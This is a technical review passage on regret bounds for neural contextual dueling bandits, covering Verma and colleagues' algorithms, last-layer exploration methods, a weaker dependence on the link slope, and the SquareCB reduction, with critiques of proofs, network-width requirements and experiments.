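The main lemma says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated score difference is within $\beta w_t$ of the truth, plus a small error from treating the network as linear. The multiplier is

$$\beta=\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\tilde d+2\ln(1/\delta)}+B\sqrt{\lambda/\kappa}+1,$$

where $B$ is the same bound on the norm of the true scores as in NeuralUCB.

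Let $W$ be the confidence width of the pair shown in a round, and let $\Delta\ge0$ be the favourite's estimated lead over the second option. The best option's true lead over the favourite is at most its estimated lead plus the confidence width for those two options. The second option maximises this sum, and its value there is $W-\Delta$, so the favourite falls short of the best option by at most $W-\Delta$. The favourite's true lead over the second option is at most $\Delta+W$, so the second option falls short of the best by at most $2W$. The average regret of the round is therefore at most $\tfrac32W$, and the weak regret is at most $W$.

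The elliptical potential lemma then bounds the sum of the squared relative widths by $2c\tilde d$, where $c\ge1$ is a limit on the squared length of a feature difference. This gives

$$R_T\le\tfrac32\,\beta\sqrt{2c\,\tilde d\,T}+1 .$$

The theorem requires scores between −1 and 1, options of length 1, an NTK matrix with no zero eigenvalue, $\lambda>\kappa$ and a very wide network. If $B$ is constant and $\lambda$ is close to $\kappa$, the main term is $\tilde d\sqrt T/\kappa$.

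For these scores, $1/\kappa$ is about 9.5. With $T=10{,}000$ and $c=1$, the main term is about $2{,}000\,\tilde d$. Regret can't exceed 20,000, so the theorem's bound is trivial unless $\tilde d$ is below 10.

The Thompson sampling version has the same rate up to logarithms but much larger constants. Its proof relies on the random draw for the best option exceeding that option's true lead with probability at least $1/(4e\sqrt\pi)$, or about 5%. Dividing by this probability raises the factor of $\tfrac32$ in the bound on a single round to about 220, and the bound also gains a logarithmic factor.

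### What changes when the data are votes

Votes determine the scores only up to an additive constant, but $B$ depends on that constant. The bound therefore holds with whichever constant gives the smallest $B$, as long as the scores stay within the assumed range.

The fitted weights lose their closed form. With numerical rewards and a linear score, the penalised least-squares solution is an explicit formula, and the proof for NeuralUCB compares the trained network with it. The logistic loss has no such formula. Verma and colleagues start instead from the fact that the gradient of the loss is zero at a minimum:

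$$\frac1m\sum_{s<t}\big(\sigma(\hat u_s)-y_s\big)\,\hat z_s+\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0)=0 .$$

Here $\hat u_s$ is the trained network's score difference for the pair in round $s$, $\hat z_s$ is the difference of its gradients at the trained weights, and $y_s$ is 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. The proof then replaces the trained network's outputs and gradients with their linear approximations and tracks the error. The rest of the proof follows the linear case.

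This argument works at any point where the gradient is exactly zero and the loss is no higher than at the start, even if that point isn't a global minimum. Gradient descent generally doesn't bring the gradient to exactly zero in a finite number of steps, and unlike NeuralUCB's theorem, this theorem has no term for stopping early.

The factor $1/\kappa$ enters as in the linear proof, but this step has a gap. Verma and colleagues define $\kappa$ as the smallest slope over the true score differences, but the proof needs a lower limit on the slope at points between the true and the estimated differences. If the network overestimates a large difference, the slope there can be smaller than $\kappa$. *Neural Logistic Bandits* avoids this problem by defining $\kappa$ over all linearised score functions whose norm is below a given limit, which makes $\kappa$ smaller and the bound larger.

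Finally, the effective dimension is now

$$\tilde d=\ln\det\Big(I+\frac\kappa\lambda\sum_{s=1}^T\sum_{i<j}z_{ij}(s)\,z_{ij}(s)^\top\Big),$$

where $z_{ij}(s)$ is the feature difference between options $i$ and $j$ in round $s$. (This definition leaves out NeuralUCB's division by a logarithm.) The sum runs over all pairs because nobody knows in advance which ones the learner will show. Verma and colleagues expect $\tilde d$ to be larger than in NeuralUCB, since there are more pairs than options, and they attribute the worse bound to the difficulty of learning from comparisons.

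The number of pairs exaggerates the increase, however. Five options form ten pairs, but the ten feature differences span at most four dimensions. For $K$ options in a round,

$$\sum_{i<j}z_{ij}z_{ij}^\top=K\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top-\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\phi_i\Big)^\top,$$

so using all pairs multiplies the information matrix by at most $K$. The factor $\kappa$, which is never above 1/4, works in the other direction. With four options or fewer and the same $\lambda$, $\tilde d$ is therefore no larger than the corresponding log-determinant for single options. The advantage disappears if $\lambda$ is as small as $\kappa$.

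### Whether the effective dimension grows slowly enough

Verma and colleagues call their bound sublinear "under some mild conditions", mainly that $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. For a fixed number of options, using pairs changes the matrix by at most a constant factor, so the known bound on the ReLU kernel's information gain, $T^{(d-1)/d}$ up to logarithms, also applies to $\tilde d$. The regret bound then grows at the same rate as NeuralUCB's.

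| Features $d$ | Known bound on $\tilde d$ | Resulting regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $T^{0.5}$ | $T$ |
| 5 | $T^{0.8}$ | $T^{1.3}$ |
| 20 | $T^{0.95}$ | $T^{1.45}$ |

None of these is informative. The upper bound on $\tilde d$ is not too pessimistic for options spread evenly over the sphere, because they contain all the frequencies that the kernel can distinguish. As with NeuralUCB, the condition can hold only if the options have some special structure.

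Verma and colleagues compare their condition with one that Bengs and colleagues use for linear scores, which requires comparisons to keep accumulating in every direction. Varied options help a linear learner with a fixed number of features meet its condition, but with a wide network they raise $\tilde d$ and make the neural condition harder to meet.

The algorithms of Verma and colleagues also lack the stages that Kassraie and Krause added to NeuralUCB, so their regret bounds still have a factor of $\tilde d$ instead of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$.

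### How wide the network has to be

The width requirement comes from the error of the linear approximation. At initialisation every option scores zero, so each vote adds $\ln2$ to the loss before division by $m$. Training doesn't raise the total loss, so the final penalty is at most $t\ln2/m$. The weights therefore move by at most $2\sqrt{t/(m\lambda)}$, the same limit as in NeuralUCB.

A general result about wide ReLU networks says that if the weights move a distance $\tau$, the output differs from its linear approximation by at most a constant times $\tau^{4/3}L^3\sqrt{m\log m}$. Verma and colleagues combine the two results and state an error of order

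$$m^{-1/6}\,T^{4/3},$$

leaving out the depth $L$, the penalty $\lambda$ and logarithms. The error enters the regret in every round. To keep the total below a constant, the error per round must fall to order $1/T$. This requires $m^{1/6}$ to be at least of order $T^{7/3}$, so $m$ must be at least of order $T^{14}$.

The exponent 4/3 on $t$ appears to be a mistake. The distance $\tau$ contains $\sqrt t$, so $\tau^{4/3}$ contains $t^{2/3}$, and *Neural Logistic Bandits* also states this power. With the smaller exponent, $m^{1/6}$ must be at least of order $T^{5/3}$, so the requirement on $m$ drops to order $T^{10}$.

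The correction makes no practical difference. Even with 100 rounds, $T^{14}$ is $10^{28}$ units per layer and $T^{10}$ is $10^{20}$. The full condition also has a factor of $L^{21}$, which is about ten billion for a network with two hidden layers ($L=3$). Exploring only through the last layer lowers the power of $T$ to 6. The theorem doesn't cover any network that anyone could build, but the exponents don't show that a narrower network would fail, because they come from worst-case estimates at every step.

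### Experiments with simulated votes

Verma and colleagues tested their algorithms on two score functions,

$$f(x)=10(x^\top\theta)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)=\cos(3x^\top\theta),$$

with 5 features and 5 options per round. Each entry of $x$ and $\theta$ was a random number between −1 and 1, and a computer generated the votes from the Bradley–Terry model. The network had two hidden layers of 50 units. Over 20 repetitions, the neural algorithms had lower average and weak regret than three linear methods: CoLSTIM and linear versions of the two neural algorithms.

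Verma and colleagues tuned the size of the exploration bonus for the linear methods and then used the same value, 1, for the neural ones, so the tuning didn't favour the networks. But the linear methods had almost no chance of doing well on these functions. Both functions give $x$ and $-x$ the same score, and the options came from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. If the learner compares random pairs, the best-fitting linear function therefore gives every option the same score. A linear method that also receives products of features would have been a stronger baseline. With 5 features there are 15 such products, including squares, and the first score function is exactly linear in them.

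The theorem also assumes scores between −1 and 1. The cosine satisfies this assumption, but the first function's scores run from 0 to about 60 for a typical $\theta$. Two options at opposite ends of that range would make $1/\kappa$ about $10^{27}$. Random options usually differ by several points, and an option that leads by 5 wins 99.3% of votes, so the comparisons are nearly noiseless.

The code departs from the theorem in several other ways:

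- It computes the exploration bonus from gradients at the current weights, recalculated for all past pairs, instead of gradients at the initial weights.
- It penalises $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$, which pulls the weights towards zero, while the theorem's penalty keeps them near their random starting values.
- It doesn't divide the gradients by $\sqrt m$.
- It retrains the network every 20 rounds, with 50 gradient steps, instead of reaching a point of zero gradient in every round.
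- It fixes the multiplier of the bonus at 1, although the theorem's value depends on $\kappa$, $B$ and $\tilde d$.

Most of these changes are common practice in neural bandits, and Verma and colleagues disclose them. The experiments test a small network that learns its own features, so they can't confirm the regret rate for a very wide one. The same is true of NeuralUCB's experiments. In further runs, regret rose with the number of features and the number of options, as it would with almost any algorithm. A test closer to the theorem would use gradients at initialization, measure $\tilde d$ and check whether regret follows the predicted growth as the network gets wider.

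As in NeuralUCB, the size of the matrix $V_t$ makes it hard to use larger networks. The matrix has about 8 million entries for the test network and would have $10^{18}$ for a network with a billion weights. Verma and colleagues suggest retraining less often and, when the bonus takes too much computation, sometimes showing random options, but their theorems don't cover either change.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask people for

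Verma and colleagues propose using their method to collect training data for RLHF. A language model would write many answers to a question, and the algorithm would choose two to show to a person. Regret may not be the right measure here, because a developer who pays people to compare answers cares mostly about the quality of the score at the end, and can often choose the questions as well as the answers.

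*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to this problem. Its algorithm, Neural-ADB, first picks the question that has the most uncertain pair of answers. It then shows the favourite answer and an optimistic or randomly drawn challenger, as before. After $T$ comparisons it returns a policy that gives the answer with the highest estimated score to every question. The measure of success is the *worst gap*, the largest difference over all questions between the scores of the best answer and the policy's answer. Verma and colleagues note from earlier work that picking questions at random can leave a gap that never shrinks.

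Their theorem says that the worst gap falls at the rate

$$\sqrt{\tilde d/T},$$

which would improve on earlier methods by a factor of about $\sqrt{\tilde d\log T}$. The proof has a serious problem, though. It bounds the uncertainty of every pair using the smallest eigenvalue of $V_T$, and it needs that eigenvalue to grow in proportion to $T$. But each comparison adds information in only one direction. If the network has more weights than there are comparisons, some directions remain untested and the smallest eigenvalue stays at its starting value. The same theorem requires an extremely wide network, so this is always the case.

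A weaker guarantee holds for a learner that always shows the most uncertain pair among all questions. The squared relative widths of the pairs it shows add up to at most $2c\tilde d$, and the largest width never increases, so after $T$ rounds no pair has a squared width above $2c\tilde d/T$. Multiplying the width by $\beta$ gives a worst gap of order $\tilde d/(\kappa\sqrt T)$, which again shrinks only if $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Neural-ADB doesn't always show the most uncertain pair, so even this argument doesn't apply to it directly.

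Verma and colleagues state that $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ when the network is wide enough, citing *Neural Dueling Bandits*. That paper assumes this growth and doesn't derive it from the width. Widening the network brings $\tilde d$ closer to its NTK value, which can still grow faster than $\sqrt T$. With 20 features, $\tilde d$ can grow like $T^{0.95}$, and even at the rate $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$, halving the gap would then take about a trillion times as many comparisons.

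The Neural-ADB paper also says that the regret bounds of the earlier algorithms carry over. This can't be right for average regret, because Neural-ADB never pairs the favourite with itself. If the best answer scores 1 and the second best 0.6, every round has an average regret of at least 0.2, so the total grows linearly with the number of rounds. The bound on weak regret still holds, because a round has no weak regret when the favourite is the best answer.

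The experiments used the two functions from the earlier paper and $2\sin(x^\top\theta)$, with 20 features, 10 options and 10 repetitions. The baselines included random selection, earlier active methods and neural versions of these. The optimistic version of Neural-ADB had the lowest average gap and average regret on all three functions, and the smallest worst gap on the square and sine functions but not on the cosine. These votes were simulated too, so the results don't show how many human comparisons the method would save.

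### A weaker dependence on the link slope

In *Neural Logistic Bandits*, Bae and Lee reduce the factor $1/\kappa$ for a related problem, in which the learner shows one option $x$ at a time and receives a yes with probability $\sigma(f(x))$ and a no otherwise. Regret is the lost probability of a yes. Verma and colleagues also give an algorithm for this problem, with a regret bound of $\tilde d\sqrt T/\kappa$.

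The factor arises because the standard proof treats every answer as equally noisy. Earlier work on linear scores weights each observation by its variance (the slope of the sigmoid), but the inequality it uses contains the term $d\ln2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. This term is harmless for ten features, but it is about 693,000 for a network with a million parameters.

Bae and Lee prove a new inequality without that term. Let $H_t$ be the information matrix with each observation weighted by its variance, and $s_t$ the sum of the feature vectors multiplied by their noise. If the noise and the features have size at most 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

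$$\sqrt{s_t^\top H_t^{-1}s_t}\le8\sqrt{\ln\frac{\det H_t}{\det\lambda I}\,\ln\frac{4t^2}\delta}+\frac4{\sqrt\lambda}\ln\frac{4t^2}\delta .$$

The earlier proof bounds a random vector in all $d$ dimensions at once. The new proof tracks a single number, the normalised size of the error, from round to round. This number's growth depends on the log-determinant, so the number of weights does not appear in the bound.

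They use the inequality in two algorithms:

- NeuralLog-UCB-1 has regret of order $\tilde d\sqrt{T/\kappa}$. The learner doesn't know the true variances, so it has to fall back on the smallest possible one when it computes its error bars, which costs a factor of $1/\sqrt\kappa$.
- NeuralLog-UCB-2 weights each observation by the slope at the network's own estimate. The main term of its regret is $\tilde d\sqrt{\kappa_*T}$, where $\kappa_*$ is the average slope at the best options, and a further term is of order $\tilde d^2/\kappa$.

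These rates omit powers of the norm limit, whose fourth power multiplies the further term. Both algorithms also raise the penalty over time based on the options that have appeared, so the learner doesn't need to know $\tilde d$ in advance.

In experiments with 20 features, 5 options and 2,000 rounds, NeuralLog-UCB-2 had the lowest regret on three synthetic functions and three classification datasets. The algorithm of Verma and colleagues had higher regret, and the linear methods had the highest. The code departs from the theory in similar ways, including by using current gradients and a hidden layer of only 20 units. It also sets $1/\kappa$ to 10 throughout, although one of the test functions is $20\cos(x^\top\theta)$, and scores near 20 would make the true value of $1/\kappa$ about 500 million.

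Bae and Lee remark that their analysis extends naturally to dueling bandits and would improve the bound of Verma and colleagues to $\tilde d\sqrt{T/\kappa}$. With scores between −1 and 1, this lowers the factor from $\kappa$ from 9.5 to about 3. They do not claim that the analysis of their second algorithm also extends to dueling bandits. If it did, the main term might no longer depend on $\kappa$, since the slope at the best pair is always 1/4.

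For a wide network, though, moving $\kappa$ into the second term may not help. That term contains $\tilde d^2$, which grows with $T$, whereas the corresponding term for a linear score is constant because the number of features is fixed. If $\tilde d$ grows like $T^{0.8}$, as it can with 5 features, then $\tilde d^2/\kappa$ grows like $T^{1.6}$ and overtakes the main term, which grows like $T^{1.3}$.

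## Exploring only through the last layer

The neural dueling method of Verma and colleagues keeps a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network. A compromise that needs less computation trains the whole network but treats only its final linear layer as uncertain. The hidden layers turn each option into a short list of features, and the learner explores as if these features were correct, so its error bars cover uncertainty in the weights on the features but not in the features.

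The first regret analysis of this approach, for numerical rewards, came from Xu, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*. (This is a different group from the one behind the result for one-layer networks.) Their network computes $h(x)=\theta^\top\phi(x;W)$, where $W$ is the hidden layers' weights, $\phi$ is the $d$ features they produce, and $\theta$ is the $d$ weights of the final layer. They set $d$ to the number of entries in $x$. In each round their algorithm, Neural-LinUCB, plays the option that maximises

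$$\theta^\top\phi(x;W)+\alpha\sqrt{\phi(x;W)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x;W)},$$

where $A$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over past choices, starting from $\lambda I$. The final layer has an explicit solution, $\theta=A^{-1}b$, where $b$ is the sum of past feature vectors, each multiplied by its reward. Gradient descent retrains the hidden layers only once every $H$ rounds.

For 54 features, $A$ has about 3,000 entries. NeuralUCB's full matrix for the same network, with 2,000 units per hidden layer, would have about 47 billion. Xu and colleagues tested such networks on bandit problems of 15,000 rounds, made from the classification datasets Statlog, Magic and Covertype. Neural-LinUCB had lower regret than a linear method, an earlier last-layer method based on Thompson sampling, and NeuralUCB. On Statlog, it took 783 seconds and NeuralUCB took 19,028, even though NeuralUCB kept only the diagonal of its matrix.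 On the other two datasets, it was about three times as fast as NeuralUCB.

Leaving out logarithms, depth and constants, the regret bound is

$$d\sqrt T+\ell\,d^{5/2}\,\frac{T}{m^{1/6}}\,E .$$

$E$ measures the mismatch between the true scores and the network's outputs over the whole run, in the same NTK-based norm that defines $B$ for NeuralUCB. The constant $\ell$ limits how fast the features' gradients vary between options. If $E$ and $\ell$ stay constant, a width of $T^3$ reduces the bound to order $\sqrt T$.

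### The dueling version

Oh, Park and Paik (2025), in *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, carry the idea over to votes. They assume that the true score is linear in $d$ unknown features,

$$f(x)=\theta^{*\top}\phi^*(x),$$

and use the same kind of network to estimate it. Training minimises a weighted logistic loss,

$$-\sum_s\frac{1}{\zeta_s^2}\log\sigma\big(h(w_s)-h(l_s)\big)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,\qquad \zeta_s=\max\{\hat\sigma_s,\varepsilon\},$$

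where $w_s$ and $l_s$ are the winner and loser of round $s$, and $\hat\sigma_s^2$ is the variance that the network predicts for the vote. The floor $\varepsilon$ stops any weight from becoming too large. After training the whole network, the learner refits $\theta$ with the hidden layers held fixed. This last step is a linear logistic regression with a penalty, so it has exactly one minimum.

The learner tracks its uncertainty with a $d\times d$ matrix, $V=\lambda I+\sum_s z_sz_s^\top/\zeta_s^2$, where $z_s$ is the feature difference of the pair in round $s$. As with linear scores, a pair with feature difference $z$ has a confidence width that is a multiple of $\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z}$. The learner can choose pairs by any of three earlier rules: the favourite and challenger of Verma and colleagues, GINOP's sum of estimated scores plus confidence width, or MaxInP's most uncertain pair of promising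 options.

Each rule also has a Thompson sampling version, in which random draws take the place of the fixed bonus.

The loss gives a vote more weight the more lopsided the network predicts the match to be. With 100 features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a vote on an even match has a weight of 4, and a vote on a match with predicted odds of 99 to 1 has a weight of 100. If the underdog wins the lopsided match, that vote adds about 166 times as much to the loss as a vote on the even match.

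This weighting suits problems in which the noise varies but every observation responds equally strongly to the unknown score. Under Bradley–Terry, a lopsided vote is less noisy, but it also responds less to a change in the scores. Oh and colleagues note that a vote's information about the score difference is proportional to the vote's variance. The ordinary logistic loss already accounts for this, and Bae and Lee's algorithm gives lopsided votes less weight, not more, in its information matrix.

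### The theorem

With high probability, and leaving out logarithms and factors such as $1/\kappa$, the total average regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{dT}+d\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T\sigma_t^2}+\frac{T\,d^3}{m^{1/6}}\,E^{4/3},$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the true variance of the vote in round $t$. The paper's summaries give simpler versions. In the published abstract, Oh and colleagues leave out the term with the width $m$, and their introduction also has $d\sqrt T$ in place of $\sqrt{dT}$.

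The $\sqrt{dT}$ term comes from the variance floor, because the learner treats every vote as if its variance were at least $\varepsilon^2$. This adds $d\varepsilon\sqrt T$ to the regret bound, and the theorem sets $\varepsilon$ to order $1/\sqrt d$, which makes the term order $\sqrt{dT}$. With 5 features and $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt5$, the weights in the loss can only range from 4 to 5, so the method hardly differs from one that ignores variance.

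Using the actual variance of each vote instead of the maximum reduces the variance term only slightly at best. The theorem assumes scores between −1 and 1, so under Bradley–Terry the variance of a vote lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and the term shrinks by a factor of at most 1.5. The reduction is even smaller for a learner that does well, because most of its votes are between nearly equal options and so have variance near 0.25.

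### Bounding the weights without a formula

Retraining changes the features of options that the learner has already compared. A change in a pair's features shifts its estimated score difference by up to $\|\theta\|$ times as much, so the proof needs a limit on the length of $\theta$. For numerical rewards, the formula $\theta=A^{-1}b$ provides a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. The logistic loss has no such formula, so Oh and colleagues find a limit in stages:

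1. As in the proof of Verma and colleagues, the loss at the start limits how far training can move the weights. Here it keeps $\theta$ within $\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{2t\ln2/\lambda}$ of its starting value after $t$ rounds. With 10,000 rounds and $\varepsilon=\lambda=1$, this distance is about 118.
2. In a wide network, retraining changes the features by at most order $m^{-1/6}$. Multiplying this by the limit of order $\sqrt t$ from stage 1, and adding up over past comparisons with the elliptical potential lemma, gives an error of order $t/m^{1/6}$ in the confidence bound. If $m$ is at least of order $t^6$, the error is constant. The estimate $\theta$ then can't be far from $\theta^*$, so its length has a limit that depends on $d$ and $\varepsilon$ but not on $t$.
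3. Using this constant limit in place of the one from stage 1 reduces the error to order $\sqrt t/m^{1/6}$.

Stage 2 sets the width requirement of $T^6$. According to Oh and colleagues, $T^3$ would be enough if $\|\theta\|$ were known from the start to be bounded by a constant. The learner could enforce such a bound by searching only among short vectors, but then the gradient of the loss may not be zero at the solution, as the proof requires.

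Stage 3 has a gap because it treats the difference between each vote and its fitted probability as mean-zero noise, although the fitted weights depend on the votes. This gap does not affect the $T^6$ width requirement, because the error from stage 2 is already constant at that width.

### Comparing the required widths

Oh and colleagues list the network widths that different proofs require for regret of order $\sqrt T$, counting only powers of $T$. The table also gives the widths for 1,000 rounds and the widths used in the papers' own experiments.

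| Method | Feedback | Required width | For $T=1{,}000$ | Width in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Rewards | $T^7$ | $10^{21}$ | 20 on synthetic problems |
| Neural-LinUCB | Rewards | $T^3$ | $10^9$ | 2,000 |
| Neural dueling bandits (Verma and colleagues) | Votes | $T^{14}$ | $10^{42}$ | 50 |
| Last-layer dueling (Oh and colleagues) | Votes | $T^6$ | $10^{18}$ | 32 to 1,000 |

A variance-aware algorithm related to Neural-LinUCB, by Bui, Mallada and Liu, also needs $T^3$. The corrected exponent reduces the $T^{14}$ to $T^{10}$, or $10^{30}$ units when $T = 1000$. The improvement to $10^{18}$ is large in theory, but two adjacent layers of that size would have $10^{36}$ weights between them.

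The $T^6$ requirement also depends on $E$ staying constant. A network that learns makes large errors in early rounds and smaller ones later, even on nearly identical options, and this change raises $E$. Suppose an option's true score is 0.4, the untrained network predicts zero, and much later the trained network correctly predicts the score of a near-copy 1 degree away. By the same calculation as for $B$, this pair alone makes $E$ at least 3.8. If the errors are bounded and the smallest NTK eigenvalue is fixed, $E$ can grow at most like $\sqrt T$. In that worst case, stage 2 needs a width of $T^{10}$ and loses its advantage over the corrected requirement of Verma and colleagues.

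### What the assumptions imply

Assuming that the true score is linear in $d$ unknown features is no restriction at all. Any score function fits this description if the first feature is the score itself and has a weight of 1. The real question is whether the network learns suitable features, and the theorem doesn't show that it does. Instead, the proof writes the true score as

$$f(x)=\theta^{*\top}\phi(x;W_{t-1})+\theta_0^\top G(x)(W^*-W_0),$$

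where $G(x)$ contains the gradients of the features at the initial weights $W_0$. The proof chooses $W^*$ to make the equation hold for every option that comes up. The part with $G$ makes up for whatever the learned features miss, and the exploration bonus ignores it.

To keep the missed part from adding much regret, both papers assume that for any two options

$$\|G(x)-G(x')\|\le\ell\,\|x-x'\|.$$

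The missed part then differs between two options by at most order $\ell E/\sqrt m$, which goes to zero as the network widens if $\ell$ and $E$ stay constant.

However, another lemma in the paper bounds the difference between the *learned* features of any two options by order $m^{-1/6}$. If both parts of the score hardly vary, the true score hardly varies either. At a width of $T^6$, all options have scores within order $1/T$ of each other, ignoring the same factors as before. A learner that showed the two worst options in every round would then have bounded total regret. Under these assumptions, the theorem covers only problems in which the learner's choices barely affect its regret.

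However, $\ell$ can't be treated as constant. The gradients of a wide network have length of order $\sqrt m$, and the smallest NTK eigenvalue can stay above zero only if the gradients of different options also differ by order $\sqrt m$. So $\ell$ has to grow at least like $\sqrt m$, and the missed part then doesn't vanish but adds a term linear in $T$ to the regret bound. Xu and colleagues say their condition holds if the data lie in a "benign subspace", and leave a closer study to future work. As they stand, neither theorem gives an informative guarantee for problems in which the scores differ by a fixed amount.

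Both papers also apply a ReLU to the last hidden layer and prescribe initial weights that make its inputs exactly zero, where the ReLU has a kink. Standard software sets the slope there to zero, so gradient descent would never change the hidden layers. Leaving out this ReLU would fix the problem.

### Experiments with votes

Oh and colleagues compared their algorithms with the neural methods of Verma and colleagues and with two linear methods, CoLSTIM and the variance-aware method of Di and colleagues. The synthetic tests reused the cosine and square functions from the experiments of Verma and colleagues, again with 5 features and 5 options per round. Oh and colleagues added a third function, $x^\top\theta\theta^\top x$, which is the square divided by ten. Over 20 repetitions, all the new algorithms had lower average regret than the baselines, although the linear methods were again very unlikely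 to do well on these functions.

The clearest gain was in speed. For 2,000 rounds, the version with a favourite and a challenger took 1.7 minutes on average, while the method of Verma and colleagues took 48.8 minutes.

Oh and colleagues turned Statlog, Magic and Covertype into dueling problems, and their algorithms mostly beat the baselines there too. On Statlog, the option with the higher category number always won, so the votes had no noise. After 200 rounds, one variance-aware algorithm had a regret of 0.017, compared with 0.199 without variance weights. Noiseless votes are the best case for variance weighting, but the theorem excludes them, as does Di and colleagues' theorem for linear scores. On the synthetic functions, the variance-aware versions were usually better.

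In longer runs on the squared function, with 5 features and 10,000 rounds, regret per round fell to between 0.39 and 0.54. Networks with 1,000 units did no better overall than networks with 500. A harder run used 20 features according to the appendix, but 100 according to the main text. In that run, the favourite-and-challenger version's regret per round fell from 9.3 after 2,000 rounds to 6.05 after 10,000.

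Oh and colleagues say this decline follows $1/\sqrt T$, but at that rate the figure would have fallen to about 4.2. Random pairs would have an average regret of nearly 6 on this problem, so 9.3 would be worse than chance. The paper therefore probably reports the sum of the two options' gaps, which would be nearly 12 for random pairs. If so, the learner had roughly halved the regret of random choice after 10,000 rounds.

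The training in the experiments also differed from the theorem's. For 1,000 rounds and a network of the required width, the theorem's step size is around $10^{-42}$, ignoring constants. The experiments used the Adam optimiser with a step size of 0.01 or 0.001. These networks could learn features, which the theorem's tiny steps practically rule out.

### What the bonus misses

Suppose answers A, B and C have scores 1, 0.6 and 0, and the hidden layers give A and B the same features, (1, 0), and C the features (0, 1). Because A and B have the same features, their estimated scores are equal and the confidence width for their difference is zero, even if the learner has never compared them. If the learner breaks ties in favour of B, it will show B against itself as soon as it is sure that B beats C, and lose 0.4 in every round from then on. These rounds produce no data from which retraining could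 learn to distinguish A from B. With a bonus based on the gradients of all the weights, the comparison of A with B would still be uncertain, because a wide network has different gradients for the two answers.

The learner can become confident too early even when the features of two answers differ a little. With 5 features, 99 votes along each direction reduce the relative width of every feature difference of length 1 to 0.1. This includes differences involving kinds of answers that the learner has never shown and that its hidden layers may represent poorly.

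Retraining can also make old evidence misleading. The matrix $V$ records each comparison using the features at the time, so after the hidden layers change, past votes count as evidence about directions that may now represent something else. In their experiments, Oh and colleagues reset $V$ at the start of each round, which the theorem doesn't cover. Rebuilding $V$ with current features removes the outdated entries but can't reveal a distinction that those features lack. If the learner occasionally showed random pairs, it would sometimes compare A with B and get data for training the hidden layers to separate them, but showing random pairs in a fixed share of rounds adds regret in proportion to $T$.

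## Reducing the problem to online regression

Exploring with error bars is awkward for a deep network because error bars over all the weights need an enormous matrix, while error bars over the last layer can miss distinctions that the hidden layers haven't learned. The learner can instead explore without error bars, by having a separate program predict outcomes and then picking options at random with probabilities that depend on the predictions. Its regret depends on how accurate the predictions are, so a regret bound for a neural score only requires a bound on the network's prediction errors.

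### SquareCB

Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, give an algorithm of this kind, called SquareCB, for numerical rewards between 0 and 1. It relies on an *online regression oracle*, a subroutine that predicts the reward $\hat y_t$ of the option $x_t$ in each round and then sees the actual reward. The proof takes for granted that the total squared error stays below some limit $R$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\big(\hat y_t-f(x_t)\big)^2\le R .$$

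The oracle's predictions must be close to the expected rewards for any sequence of options, including sequences that depend on earlier predictions. Under realizability, this holds with high probability if the oracle's squared error on the observed rewards is only slightly larger than that of the best function in the class. The difference between the two errors is the *regression regret*.

In each round, SquareCB asks the oracle for a prediction for all $K$ options. If $b$ is the option with the highest prediction, every other option $x$ gets the probability

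$$p(x)=\frac{1}{K+\gamma(\hat y_b-\hat y_x)},$$

and $b$ gets the rest. This rule is called inverse gap weighting. The table applies it to answers A, B and C with $\gamma=50$, first with an early estimate that is far too low for A and later with correct estimates.

| Option | True score | Early estimate | Probability | Later estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 7.7% | 1 | 93.8% |
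| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 89.3% | 0.6 | 4.3% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3.0% | 0 | 1.9% |

In the early round the learner mostly plays B, and its expected regret is 0.39. But it has a 7.7% chance of playing A, where the prediction is off by 0.6, so the oracle's expected squared error is 0.028. The proof shows that regret always comes with prediction error in this way. In every round,

$$\text{expected regret}\le\frac{2K}{\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{4}\times\text{expected squared error}.$$

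Here the right-hand side is $0.12+0.35=0.47$. The first term accounts for the regret from exploring, which stays small because the probability of choosing an option falls as its predicted gap grows.

Adding up the rounds and balancing the two terms gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KTR}$. The exact theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most

$$4\sqrt{KTR}+8\sqrt{KT\ln(2/\delta)} .$$

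The inequality doesn't depend on the function class, so it would hold even if the true scores changed arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the oracle kept predicting them well. This is why SquareCB works on classes where optimism fails. On the class with $N$ questions and $N$ rival functions, an optimistic learner loses $N/2$, or 5,000 for $N=10{,}000$. A finite class has an oracle with $R$ of order $\log|\mathcal F|$, so SquareCB's bound is about 430, ignoring constants.

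Realizability only has to hold approximately. If some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true function everywhere, the expected regret increases by at most $5\varepsilon\sqrt K\,T$. With five options and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the increase is at most about 0.11 per round.

The bound's main weakness is the factor $\sqrt K$, which no rule that works with every oracle can avoid. This factor makes the bound useless if the options are all the answers a language model could write, but not if they are five candidates the model has already written. Foster and Rakhlin also give a version for options in a $d$-dimensional unit ball, with $\sqrt d$ in place of $\sqrt K$, but it requires scores that are linear in the option. Without some such restriction, it would contradict the hidden-cap example.

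A large gap between the options doesn't remove the factor $\sqrt T$ either. For every $T$, Foster and Rakhlin construct a class of at most $\sqrt{2T}$ functions with two options, no noise and a gap of more than 1/4 between them. Every algorithm has expected regret of at least $\sqrt T/16$ on some problem with this class.

In 2020, Foster and Rakhlin knew of no general-purpose algorithm with provably optimal regret that was in large-scale use. SquareCB is now part of Meta's Pearl library and of Vowpal Wabbit, the library behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer. In their monograph, Foster and Rakhlin also list deployments of SquareCB or its weighting rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

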